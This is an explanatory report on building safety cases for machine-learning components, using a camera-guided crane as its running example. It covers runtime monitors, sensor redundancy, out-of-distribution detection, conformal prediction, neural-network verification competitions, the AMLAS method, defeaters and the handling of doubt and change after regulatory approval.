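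The dutyholder therefore has to measure c on the demands where the model fails, and these are rare. Under the rule used for weld inspectors, catching 29 failures out of 29 supports a claim that c is at least 0.9, at 95 per cent confidence. A network that fails on 1 per cent of demands needs about 2,900 demands to produce 29 failures. Testing the complete system against a limit of 10⁻³ takes 2,995 demands, so measuring c in ordinary operation requires almost as many. Testers can collect failures faster by staging approaches in fog or with crouching dummies, but they then have to reweight the results to match the mix of failures in the yard.

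Engineers can establish c from the design for some failures. A well-built speed limiter stops every command above its limit, so c is close to 1 for excessive speed but 0 for failures to detect workers. Averaging the two values would hide this difference.

### False alarms and the safe state

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 288,000 frames in an eight-hour shift. If the monitor wrongly flags one frame in 100,000, it stops the crane about three times a shift. Bloomfield and colleagues list monitors that intervene too readily as something that can undermine a safety case, because their interventions can make the wider system less safe. A sudden stop makes a heavy load swing, and operators who tire of needless stops may look for ways to switch the monitor off. Designers can require the monitor to flag three frames in a row before it stops the load. That removes many false alarms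 but delays the stop by 0.3 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about half a metre.

A monitor also needs a safe action to trigger when it detects a problem. Bloomfield and colleagues describe recovery actions that range from a brief correction to running at reduced speed, pausing in a safe state or abandoning the task. Stopping is often a good choice for a crane, but an aircraft on final approach cannot stop, and Waymo's stationary cars held up an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. Adelard expects that a conventional system will rarely be able to take over a task that needed AI, so control will probably pass to a person. The safety case must then show that this person will be alert and have the information and time needed to act.

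The monitor must intervene before the system becomes unsafe. Adelard describes an operating envelope that must lie inside both the region where the system is safe and the region where it works well. If the envelope is too wide, the monitor reacts too late, and if it is too narrow, the system loses the benefits that justified using AI. A dutyholder may have to accept a narrower operating domain that sensors can check, or change the site, for example by installing floodlights.

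### Failures that no monitor can see

A monitor that checks only outputs cannot distinguish a missed worker from an empty yard. Adelard notes more generally that a wrong but highly plausible answer may show no symptom. Such a monitor also will not flag an abrupt swing between two answers if both are within the permitted limits.

The monitor needs its own source of information to catch a worker the network misses. The dutyholder could fit a laser scanner that stops the load whenever anything comes within three metres, but it would also stop the load for forklift trucks and stacked pallets, which is why the site wanted a network that recognises people.

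Designers do not need to detect errors if every possible output is safe, as when a model adjusts a control setting only within a range that engineers have shown to be safe. Adelard points out that a random number generator would meet the same condition, so the dutyholder still has to show that the model is worth having. Monitors are more effective where a conventional program can check each answer before anyone uses it. If a model proposes 1,000 designs for a component and a trusted calculation rejects the 999 bad ones, the model's failure rate hardly matters.

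### Voting among sensors

Redundancy means using several components for one job, so that the system survives when one of them fails. Suppose five sensors each detect a worker 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and the crane stops if at least three detect someone. The chance of a correct stop is the sum of the chances that five, four or three sensors are right:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991

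In this example from the 2021 report for ONR, voting cuts the miss rate from 10 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The report adds that the safety case needs evidence that the sensors fail independently.

Shared training data are a common reason why sensors do not fail independently. If developers train all five networks on images without a single crouching worker, all five may miss one, and the vote will then be unanimously wrong. Suppose that 2 per cent of approaches cause every sensor to fail, and that each sensor's other failures are independent and bring its total to 10 per cent. The vote then fails on about 2.5 per cent of approaches, almost three times the figure calculated by assuming independence. Adding sensors of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 2 per cent.

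Weather also links failures, even between sensors with nothing else in common. If two cameras each miss 5 per cent of people in dry weather and 25 per cent in rain, and it rains half the time, each misses 15 per cent on average. Both miss the same person in 3.25 per cent of approaches, rather than the 2.25 per cent found by multiplying the averages, because nearly all the joint misses happen in rain. Bloomfield and colleagues expect rain to cause different errors in different sensors, which gives the system a chance to notice them. A type of object new to all the sensors is more dangerous, because they may agree on the wrong answer.

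Testers can measure how much sensor failures depend on each other by running all the sensors on the same approaches and counting joint misses. If two cameras each miss 15 per cent of people and fail independently, 1,000 approaches should produce about 22 joint misses. Sixty joint misses would refute the independence claim. A test that reports only each camera's average miss rate cannot reveal this dependence.

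Designers reduce dependence between components by making them different. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest different types of input, such as laser and camera data, and separate computers for the model and its monitor. Two networks with different designs but the same training images offer less protection, because both learned what to recognise from the same images.

Under a voting rule that lets any one of five sensors stop the load, the system misses a person only when all five fail, but a false alarm from any of them also stops the load. Some systems also compare each sensor's reading with a prediction based on the previous few moments. If only one camera disagrees with the prediction, that camera is probably at fault, but if most sensors disagree, something in the yard has probably changed.

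### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks often give confident answers to images unlike any in their training data. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to recognise such inputs so that the system can reject them or ask a person. Most widely used detectors are post-hoc, meaning developers add them to a finished network. They calculate a score from the network's outputs or internal values, such as its confidence in its top answer, and flag inputs whose score crosses a threshold. If detection worked reliably, the dutyholder could claim that the system acts only in conditions its tests covered.

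Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors in *OpenMIBOOD* on three medical tasks with realistic shifts. One network learned to recognise surgical instruments in smoke-free frames from gallbladder operations at one hospital, and the detectors had to flag frames with smoke or different instruments. Another learned to spot Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and the detectors were tested on scans from a different machine, scans from patients with strokes or tumours, and scans of other organs. Methods that had done best on everyday photographs did not reliably do well on these medical tasks. Gutbrod and colleagues also describe an earlier medical contest in which results varied so much between types of anomaly that no method was ready for clinical use.

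Newer tests show the same unevenness. *TASTE* (2026), which proposes its own detector, used images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and snow, at five strengths. Detection varied substantially between data sets and kinds of damage. *ODP-Bench* (2025) covers a related task, estimating a model's accuracy on a new batch of unlabelled data. It applied ten methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. The methods worked on some shifts, such as artificial damage, but not on the full range of real ones. An operator could use such an estimate to decide when to retest the model.

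Benchmarks often report how many unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. On the crane, rejecting 5 per cent of familiar frames would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. To limit false alarms to one a shift, the threshold would have to accept all but one in 288,000 familiar frames. The detector would then accept more unfamiliar frames too, and the benchmark figure does not measure how many more.

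An unfamiliar input also does not always cause an error. The network may recognise a worker in a new style of jacket and still miss one in ordinary clothes behind a familiar pallet. According to *OODBench* (2026), researchers have shifted from detecting new categories of object towards recognising the inputs that a model gets wrong. This is more useful for a safety case, because c in the formula p(1 − c) is the share of the model's failures that the detector catches.

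Adelard concludes that monitors for unfamiliar inputs "should not be heavily relied upon" at present. These monitors learn what is familiar from the training data, so they inherit any gaps or imbalances in it. Some also reduce the accuracy of the model they protect. A dutyholder who uses one should test it on types of shift that its developers never used for tuning, such as dust if they set the threshold with rain.

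### Confidence scores

Some networks report their own confidence. In one method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, a network learns to give a confidence value c (unrelated to the monitor's c) along with each prediction. During training, the program replaces the prediction with a mixture of prediction and correct answer:

adjusted prediction = c × prediction + (1 − c) × correct answer

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.3 to the correct answer, "person". If it outputs a confidence of 0.2, the adjusted probability is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86, which greatly reduces its penalty for being wrong. A separate penalty for low confidence keeps the network from outputting low confidence on every input. The network therefore learns to output low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

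The resulting value can help detect unfamiliar situations, but it is not a probability, so a reported 0.99 does not mean the network is right 99 times in 100. Adelard advises against using such values in reliability calculations. Developers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever they retrain the network.

Another method alters the features of the input that influenced the answer most and counts how often the answer stays the same. If 80 of 100 altered copies keep the original answer, the confidence is 0.8. This can reveal a fragile answer, but a network can give the same wrong answer about an unfamiliar object for every altered copy. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend the method only alongside other monitors. Choosing a method is also difficult. They cite a comparison that found more than 50 confidence measures for judging distance from stereo images,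 the technique the Munich crane uses.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin with a mathematical guarantee. It treats the model as a sealed box, so the guarantee holds even for a poor model, although the margin will then be wide. For the crane it could work as follows:

1. Testers stage 199 approaches that played no part in training. For each one they record the largest amount by which the system overestimated the distance between the person and the load. If the system missed the person, they record an infinite error.
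2. They rank the 199 errors from smallest to largest. For 95 per cent coverage they take the one in position 0.95 × (199 + 1) = 190. Suppose it is 0.6 metres.
3. In service, the system subtracts 0.6 metres from every distance it estimates.

The second step is calibration, and its guarantee follows from how the errors rank. If the next approach arises in the same way as the 199, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 190th smallest of the 199 errors is therefore at least 190 in 200, or 95 per cent. Testers have to rank whole approaches rather than individual frames because errors in neighbouring frames are related.

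The dutyholder can then claim that, on average, the person is no closer than the corrected distance in at least 95 per cent of approaches. The size of the margin matters as much as the percentage, because a margin of 20 metres would satisfy almost any guarantee but prevent the crane from working. Similarly, for a model that classifies weld echoes, the method produces a set of possible answers. A set that always contains both "crack" and "weld edge" will include the right answer but won't help to tell the two apart.

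Average coverage can also hide a dangerous condition. If 60 per cent of approaches happen by day and 40 per cent at night, coverage of 100 per cent by day and 87.5 per cent at night gives 95 per cent overall. The dutyholder can calibrate separately for night work if it has enough night approaches, but no practical amount of calibration data can guarantee 95 per cent coverage for each individual approach.

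The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples that testers might have collected. To reach 99.9 per cent coverage they need at least 999 approaches, and the margin is then the largest error among them. But there is a 37 per cent chance that this margin has a failure rate above one in 1,000. To rule this out with 95 per cent confidence they need 2,995 approaches, the same number as for a failure-free trial, so conformal prediction does not reduce the testing needed to show a low failure rate.

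Distribution shift invalidates the rank argument. If the site replaces a camera or winter begins, new errors no longer arise in the same way as the calibration errors, but the system will go on subtracting 0.6 metres without any sign that the guarantee has lapsed. The dutyholder can check coverage by staging 100 new approaches. If coverage is still 95 per cent, about five errors should exceed the margin, and 12 or more would do so in fewer than one in 200 such checks.

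### Proving that a network cannot give a forbidden answer

Formal verification proves mathematically that a statement holds for every input in a region, whereas tests can only sample them. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers built 45 small networks to give its advice. Each takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible answers, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The aircraft follows the answer with the lowest score. One requirement is that if another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and closing fast, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

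Infinitely many inputs meet that description. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, covers them all by calculating limits on each neuron's output. In a toy network with two neurons, the input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the designer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

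1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2. This is too loose, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons are never active together.
2. The verifier splits the region. If x is 0 or more, the second neuron outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1.
3. The limit holds in both halves, so it holds for every input.

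A verifier repeats this until it has proved every piece, found an input that breaks the requirement, or run out of time. Each neuron can double the number of pieces. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ pieces would be far too many to check, so the best tools work mainly by tightening the limits to avoid splitting.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The three tools proved 139 requirements and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each counterexample gives engineers an exact situation to replay in a simulator. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu questions, some runs took days and others never finished.

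A proof supports a stronger claim than any trial because it rules out the forbidden answer for every input in the region. It does not show that the five input numbers are accurate, that a sequence of correct answers keeps the aircraft apart, or that the designers thought of every requirement. It also usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by relaxing the requirements slightly, so one tool could prove a requirement that another appeared to refute, and both could be scored as right. In 2026 the organisers checked counterexamples against the original requirements. Rounding matters in aviation because developers convert a trained model to run on the aircraft's computer, and an applicant may need to verify the converted version.

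### Current limits on network size

The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, performed on networks of different sizes. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a question is settled if the tool produced a proof or a counterexample.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
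| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Large photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of parameters. The largest network had only 18 questions, and in some of them only one pixel could change. Transformers, a design also used in language models, contain operations that are harder to bound. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer task and the two medium-sized photograph tasks, and removed questions that simple methods could prove, so the percentages describe the harder ones. On traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples but never proved any of the networks robust.

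The requirements for image networks are also narrow. Each transformer question is whether the network's answer stays the same when every colour value in one photograph shifts by at most one step in 255, a change that people would hardly notice. A proof for one photograph of a standing worker does not cover a crouching one. A verifier cannot prove that the crane's network finds every worker, because nobody can fully define what a person looks like.

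Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. On CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary networks exceed 98 per cent, one such network classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly. It was proved to stay correct on 66.0 per cent of images when each pixel value changed by up to two steps in 255. For changes of up to eight steps, a similar network classified 57.2 per cent correctly and had proofs for 35.5 per cent.

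The competition task most similar to the crane's uses a simplified object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The verifier has to prove that at least one box still detects the object after small changes to the image, and α,β-CROWN did so in 66 of 72 cases. In an image of that size, a person 20 metres away could take up only a few pixels.

One way round the problem is to generate the images with a second network. Researchers joined an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The combined network's only inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that vary the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about it. A crane supplier could use a similar generator controlled by a worker's distance and posture. The proof would cover every image the generator can produce, but the dutyholder would still need evidence that real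 images look like them.

Small networks with a few physical inputs are therefore the best candidates for verification in a safety case. The top two tools settled all 92 questions about networks that certify that a controller is stable or stays within safe limits. These networks had two to six inputs. The choice of tool still matters, because the third-placed tool settled only 8 of the 80 questions about stability. Nuclear and aviation designers could keep a safety-critical network this small and process images in a separate component protected by other means.

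### Testing the verifiers

A verifier is software and can be wrong. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect verdict or reported a counterexample without the evidence to support it. This happened once with the winning tool, 94 times with the fourth-place tool and 955 times with an early, unfinished tool.

Organisers look for such errors with questions whose answers they already know. One set consists of logic puzzles converted into networks, half with solutions and half without. Another contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. Other sets are weaker checks. On the image-transformer set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the next best tool proved 123. The designers of that set had already removed most questions with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time could get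 a perfect score.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This would be a large improvement for regulators, because an inspector would have to trust only the small checking program. Until then, a dutyholder can run two independently written verifiers on the same question and investigate any disagreement.

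### Explanation tools

Explanation tools are meant to show why a model gave an answer. For an image, many of them produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer. According to the 2021 report for ONR, regulators are interested in these tools because the opacity of machine-learning systems leaves "their biases unclear and their malfunctions mysterious". Engineers hope to use the tools to find faults, such as a network recognising workers by the yellow floor they usually stand on. Operators hope to use them to judge when to overrule an answer.

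Adelard divides an operator's response to an error into steps, from suspecting an error, through explanation and investigation, to control and correction. An explanation can help with the middle steps, but it helps little with the first when the network misses a worker, because nothing appears on the screen for the operator to question.

Controlled tests have given reasons for caution about saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained values in a network's later layers with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Some methods then produced a different map, as they should, but guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, produced almost the same one. Its maps traced the outlines of objects, which an inspector could have mistaken for evidence about the network's reasoning.

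Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked about 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its answers, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to absorb. The participants were not trained inspectors, and pricing flats is very different from inspecting welds, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

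A dutyholder who wants credit for an explanation tool can test it the same way as a monitor. Qualified analysts would review a mix of radiographs that the model had judged correctly and incorrectly, and the test would randomly assign which analysts see the explanations. The share of the model's errors that the analysts catch is c. If explanations raised c from 0.5 to 0.6, the remaining risk would fall by a fifth. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gain, the test would need nearly 400 model errors in each group, more than most weld programmes could supply.

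## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The crane's dutyholder may now hold a benchmark score, a log of 2,995 staged approaches without a miss, test results for a monitor and a proof about the speed limiter. The safety case must explain what each result shows and why the results are enough together. British nuclear safety cases commonly set this out as claims, arguments and evidence. The log is evidence because it records facts. The claim is that the system misses at most one in 1,000 people who walk into the load's path. The argument is that the log supports this claim because the dummies moved as people do in the yard, the testers could recognise every miss, and nobody has changed the system since.

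Each step of that reasoning could be wrong even if the log is accurate. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the term "side claims" for the extra justifications and assumptions that an argument needs. One side claim here is that the dummies moved as people do, which needs its own evidence, such as video of the yard. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a related practice of writing two linked arguments. The first leads from the evidence to the safety claim, and the second gives reasons to trust the first argument's stated conditions, evidence and reasoning.

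### Which evidence supports which claim

For the mock safety cases in its 2025–26 sandbox, ONR used three main claims.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | Hazard analysis, stopping-distance calculations, sandboxes, demonstrators, incidents at other sites | Dangers that nobody thought of |
| The system meets them initially | Failure-free trials, blind tests, comparisons with current practice, formal proofs, tests of monitors, benchmarks | Conditions that nobody tested |
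| The system meets them in the future | Change procedures, repeat tests, records from service | Changes that nobody noticed |

Trials and benchmarks mainly support the second claim. They cannot establish the first, because testers use the requirements to decide what to test and what counts as a failure. If the crane's requirements cover people who walk into the load's path but not a rigger who climbs onto the load, 2,995 successful stops are no evidence about the rigger. A trial might expose the gap by luck, but a clean record does not show that the requirements are complete. A trial also cannot settle whether one miss in 1,000 is acceptable, because that depends on how badly a miss would injure someone and what other protection the site could reasonably add.

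Tests before approval cannot establish the third claim either, because it concerns cameras, clothing and software versions that do not exist yet. For this claim, the dutyholder can only offer evidence about its procedures, such as who checks for changes and how quickly they can stop the crane.

All three claims have to be true. If the dutyholder is 95 per cent confident in each, it can rely on only 85 per cent confidence that all three are true, because the three 5 per cent doubts could add up to 15 per cent.

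### The York method, stage by stage

ONR's sandbox participants attended a workshop where they learned the University of York's procedure for machine-learning components, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the procedure into six stages and 17 activities. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in an argument pattern, a template of claims with blanks for the details of their system.

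1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must meet. In the guidance's example, a car's detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The model's share can be smaller if conventional equipment or a person also guards against the hazard.
2. **Requirements.** Engineers translate that share into something they can measure on a model. For the crossing, no predicted box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This rule does not limit how often the model may miss a pedestrian, so it needs a companion that does.
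3. **Data.** Developers write requirements for the training and test data, then collect the data and validate them. Adelard suggests judging such data by their relevance to the use, their integrity and whether there are enough of them.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, test them and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** Testers try the chosen model on inputs that played no part in training.
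6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the system and test the two together.

The stages form a loop. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a model fails to meet its requirements under certain conditions at stage 5. The developers study those conditions, revise the robustness requirements at stage 2 and collect more data at stage 3. The final test then needs fresh data, as repeated blind tests do.

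AMLAS covers only the model and its installation. Its top claim explicitly assumes that engineers have correctly worked out the system's requirements, and the dutyholder has to justify that assumption elsewhere. A supplier could complete all 17 activities for a crane whose requirements omit the rigger on the load. AMLAS organises the evidence for the first two sandbox claims but sets no general pass mark. The dutyholder still has to decide how much evidence is enough and what happens when the model changes.

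Reusing argument patterns saves work and spreads good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous where the argument does not apply. For example, a pattern that worked for road signs may have no place to record that a crane's load hides people behind it.

### Defeaters and the weight of evidence

Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to build such arguments. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they call for reasoning in which the conclusion follows from the premises wherever possible, and for an active search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case.

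A defeater can cast doubt on the reasoning or on the claim itself. The fact that every dummy stood upright weakens the link between the crane's log and its claim, although the claim might still be true. A report that the system missed two crouching workers last week is evidence that the claim is false. The dutyholder can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why that doubt is tolerable. Assessors should stop looking for defeaters only when they have searched so thoroughly that they do not expect any new information to change their decision.

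Counting the defeaters a dutyholder has answered is a poor measure of progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports "x out of y" defeaters resolved. A crane's safety case could score 19 out of 20 even if the unresolved defeater is a serious one, such as trials that used only upright dummies. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and of confidence measures that people manipulate to look rigorous. It recommends recording why each defeater was raised, its potential impact and, above all, why it was dismissed.

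Assurance 2.0 also weighs evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its denial. One measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds in favour of the claim by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

Suppose that 95 per cent of detectors that meet the crane's 10⁻³ claim pass the supplier's benchmark, as do 80 per cent of those that do not. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19. The table compares this with other results for an assessor who starts at 50 per cent confidence. In the trials, a good system fails once in 10,000 demands.

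| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the benchmark | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Fail on the benchmark | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 299 clean approaches, where a bad system fails once in 100 demands | 0.97 | 0.05 | 20 | 95% |
| 299 clean approaches, where a bad system fails just over once in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 57% |

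The ratios confirm that a low benchmark score is more informative than a high one. The last two rows describe the same trial, whose weight as evidence depends on how bad the assessor thinks a bad system would be. A dutyholder who quotes only the ratio of 20 ignores systems that narrowly miss the target, which are the hardest to detect. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that no universal threshold exists for a sufficient weight of evidence, because the threshold depends on the system's use and how critical it is to safety.

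### The arithmetic of doubt

Even strong evidence leaves some doubt, and a small doubt can outweigh a very low failure rate. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out how much:

1. The assessor is confident, with probability 1 − x, that the probability of failure on demand is below y. The doubt x covers everything that could be wrong, including the assumptions.
2. In the worst case, all the confident belief sits at y itself, and the doubt falls on a system that fails every time.
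3. The chance that the next demand fails is then at most (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the crane meets 10⁻³ can therefore claim only that its chance of failure is no more than about 5 per cent. To support a failure chance of 10⁻³, the assessor has to prove a stricter bound and be nearly certain of it.

| Bound y that the assessor argues for | Confidence needed to support 10⁻³ |
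|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.95% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.91% |
| 0, a perfect system | 99.9% |

A stricter bound hardly reduces the confidence needed, because almost all the permitted risk comes from doubt about whether the bound holds. For a 10⁻⁵ requirement, the assessor would need more than 99.999 per cent confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues thought real experts would never express that much confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

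The system has stopped for 2,995 dummies, which rules out the worst case, in which it fails every time, for demands like those in the trial. The formula matters most for doubts that the trial cannot reduce, such as whether the dummies were representative. An assessor can also make the worst case less severe by setting a ceiling on the failure probability. If separate evidence proved that this probability could not exceed 10⁻² even when the main argument was wrong, then 91 per cent confidence in 10⁻⁴ would be enough to support 10⁻³. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such ceilings but consider them harder to defend. A simple conventional safeguard, such as strong containment around a robot, is one way to provide them.

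Doubt also affects ordinary judgements. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 experts a case study of a nuclear safety function and asked how likely it was to fail. Three doubted the function and gave very high failure rates. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it met SIL 2 or better, yet their beliefs implied an average failure probability of about 0.01, on the boundary with the weaker SIL 1. Their distribution of belief was lopsided because a failure probability can be far higher than expected but cannot fall below zero, and the bad possibilities raised the average.

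Assessors already allow for this informally. At Sizewell B, doubts about how the developers had produced the protection software led to a tenfold reduction in the reliability claim. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested a reduction of at least two SILs where a case rests on having followed a good process. A neural network's safety case may need a similar discount, because evidence that a developer followed AMLAS carefully is also mainly about process. Bloomfield and colleagues also supported a companion principle to ALARP, under which a dutyholder should be as confident in its claim as is reasonably practicable. Further testing can satisfy this principle without altering the system.

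### Operating a system while doubt remains

If the arithmetic is right, regulators routinely approve systems whose safety they cannot have established. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, accept this and examine the consequences. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of a claim that passed an elaborate approval process but proved wrong in operation. In slides, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider an assessor who is 90 per cent confident in a claim of one mishap in a million missions. Even with that confidence, the chance of a mishap on the first mission could be as high as 0.1.

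That bound falls quickly with experience, because a very bad system would soon reveal itself. Applying the same worst-case reasoning after each failure-free run gives these figures:

| Missions without a mishap | Highest chance of a mishap on the next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

After 1,000 missions, the bound is 2,500 times lower than at the start but still 40 times higher than the claim. The calculation requires the same conditions as the formula for failure-free trials. It supports allowing limited early operation and then expanding it, but a regulator still has to ask who bears the risk of the first missions.

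Bishop and colleagues also recommend "fall-back" arguments, which support a more modest level of safety in case the main argument is wrong. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that the crane's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴ and, because of an interlocked fence, 99.9 per cent sure that it is at most 10⁻². The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is then about 1.6 × 10⁻³, compared with 5 × 10⁻² without the fence. The fall-back argument is far easier to make than the main one, yet it reduces the bound about thirtyfold.

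The size of the initial doubt remains a judgement, but the record of past safety claims can inform it. Bishop and colleagues propose studying how often each kind of accepted claim has proved wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says accepted claims often prove wrong, and not only because of dishonesty or regulatory capture. Machine-learning systems have too short a history to give a reliable figure, which is a reason to start with more doubt.

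### Independence and the two-part test

Several pieces of evidence strengthen a case only if they do not share a weakness. Ten benchmark passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.19 each would multiply the odds by 5.6 if they were independent. If all ten used photographs from the same training collection, they might count for little more than one. A dutyholder should therefore list what each piece of evidence depends on, including the images, the simulator, the labellers and the company that paid for the work. If the benchmark, the blind test and the monitor's calibration all use the same labels, one labelling error could undermine all three.

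Britain's two-part test, which requires production excellence and independent confidence-building measures, relies on separate teams for independence. The 2021 report for ONR found it unclear what this separation should achieve. It might be meant to avoid shared software tools, a shared mindset, failures of one organisation or faults in the underlying theory, but the guidance does not specify which. A second team that tests the crane's network on the supplier's images avoids only some of these.

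In 2026, Adelard proposed considering more detailed claims and "property-based" arguments as a replacement for the two-part test. At present, a dutyholder gains credit partly for using the techniques a standard recommends for a given safety class. A property-based case would start with what the system must do, such as "the load stops within 1.5 seconds" or "the detector misses at most one crouching worker in 500", and then provide evidence of each property. This approach suits machine learning in one respect, because machine learning has few settled techniques to give credit for.

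Many techniques do not measure a system property directly. A timing test does, but a review that finds and removes 12 labelling errors shows only that the data have improved. The 2021 report found a lack of theories connecting the results of techniques to system-level properties. An earlier project on small programmable devices had tried to make this connection. Standards committees mostly relied on experience and did not preserve the reasons for their choices. A technique can also improve systems on average without improving a particular one. For example, developing software in several different versions tends to increase reliability, but an assessor still has to measure whether it did so in the system under review.

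Dropping the two parts would also remove a simple rule that somebody other than the supplier must examine the finished product. A property-based framework could keep that protection by making independence a separate claim. The 2021 report advised first modelling the different readings of the present test to see which leads to better regulatory decisions. That would be sensible before abolishing the test, since the new approach faces the same gaps in theory.

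### Change after approval

The change assessment that ONR recommends would cover the system's inputs, data quality, model behaviour and the safety functions that depend on it. For the crane, it might give these results.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence the dutyholder must renew |
|---|---|---|
| New display for the driver | Tests of the detector | Tests of how drivers respond |
| Faster load | Recorded detections, rescored with fewer tolerable misses | Stopping distances and staged approaches |
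| New type of camera | Hazard analysis | Benchmarks, trials and the monitor's thresholds |
| Retrained network | Hazard analysis and tests of the brakes | The count of failure-free trials and the monitor's catch rate |
| Night work begins | Daytime results | Everything that depends on light |

The last change might involve no engineering work, so a shift manager could invalidate the safety case without knowing it. The dutyholder needs a rule that links the work schedule to the operating domain. Suppliers cause a similar problem if they update a model remotely, so ONR wants contracts to provide for secure and traceable updates.

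In the United States, a 2022 law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device, so that some later changes are agreed in advance. Under the FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan generally need fresh review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A later product that uses the device as its comparison must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, not one altered under the plan, which limits gradual decline from one product to the next.

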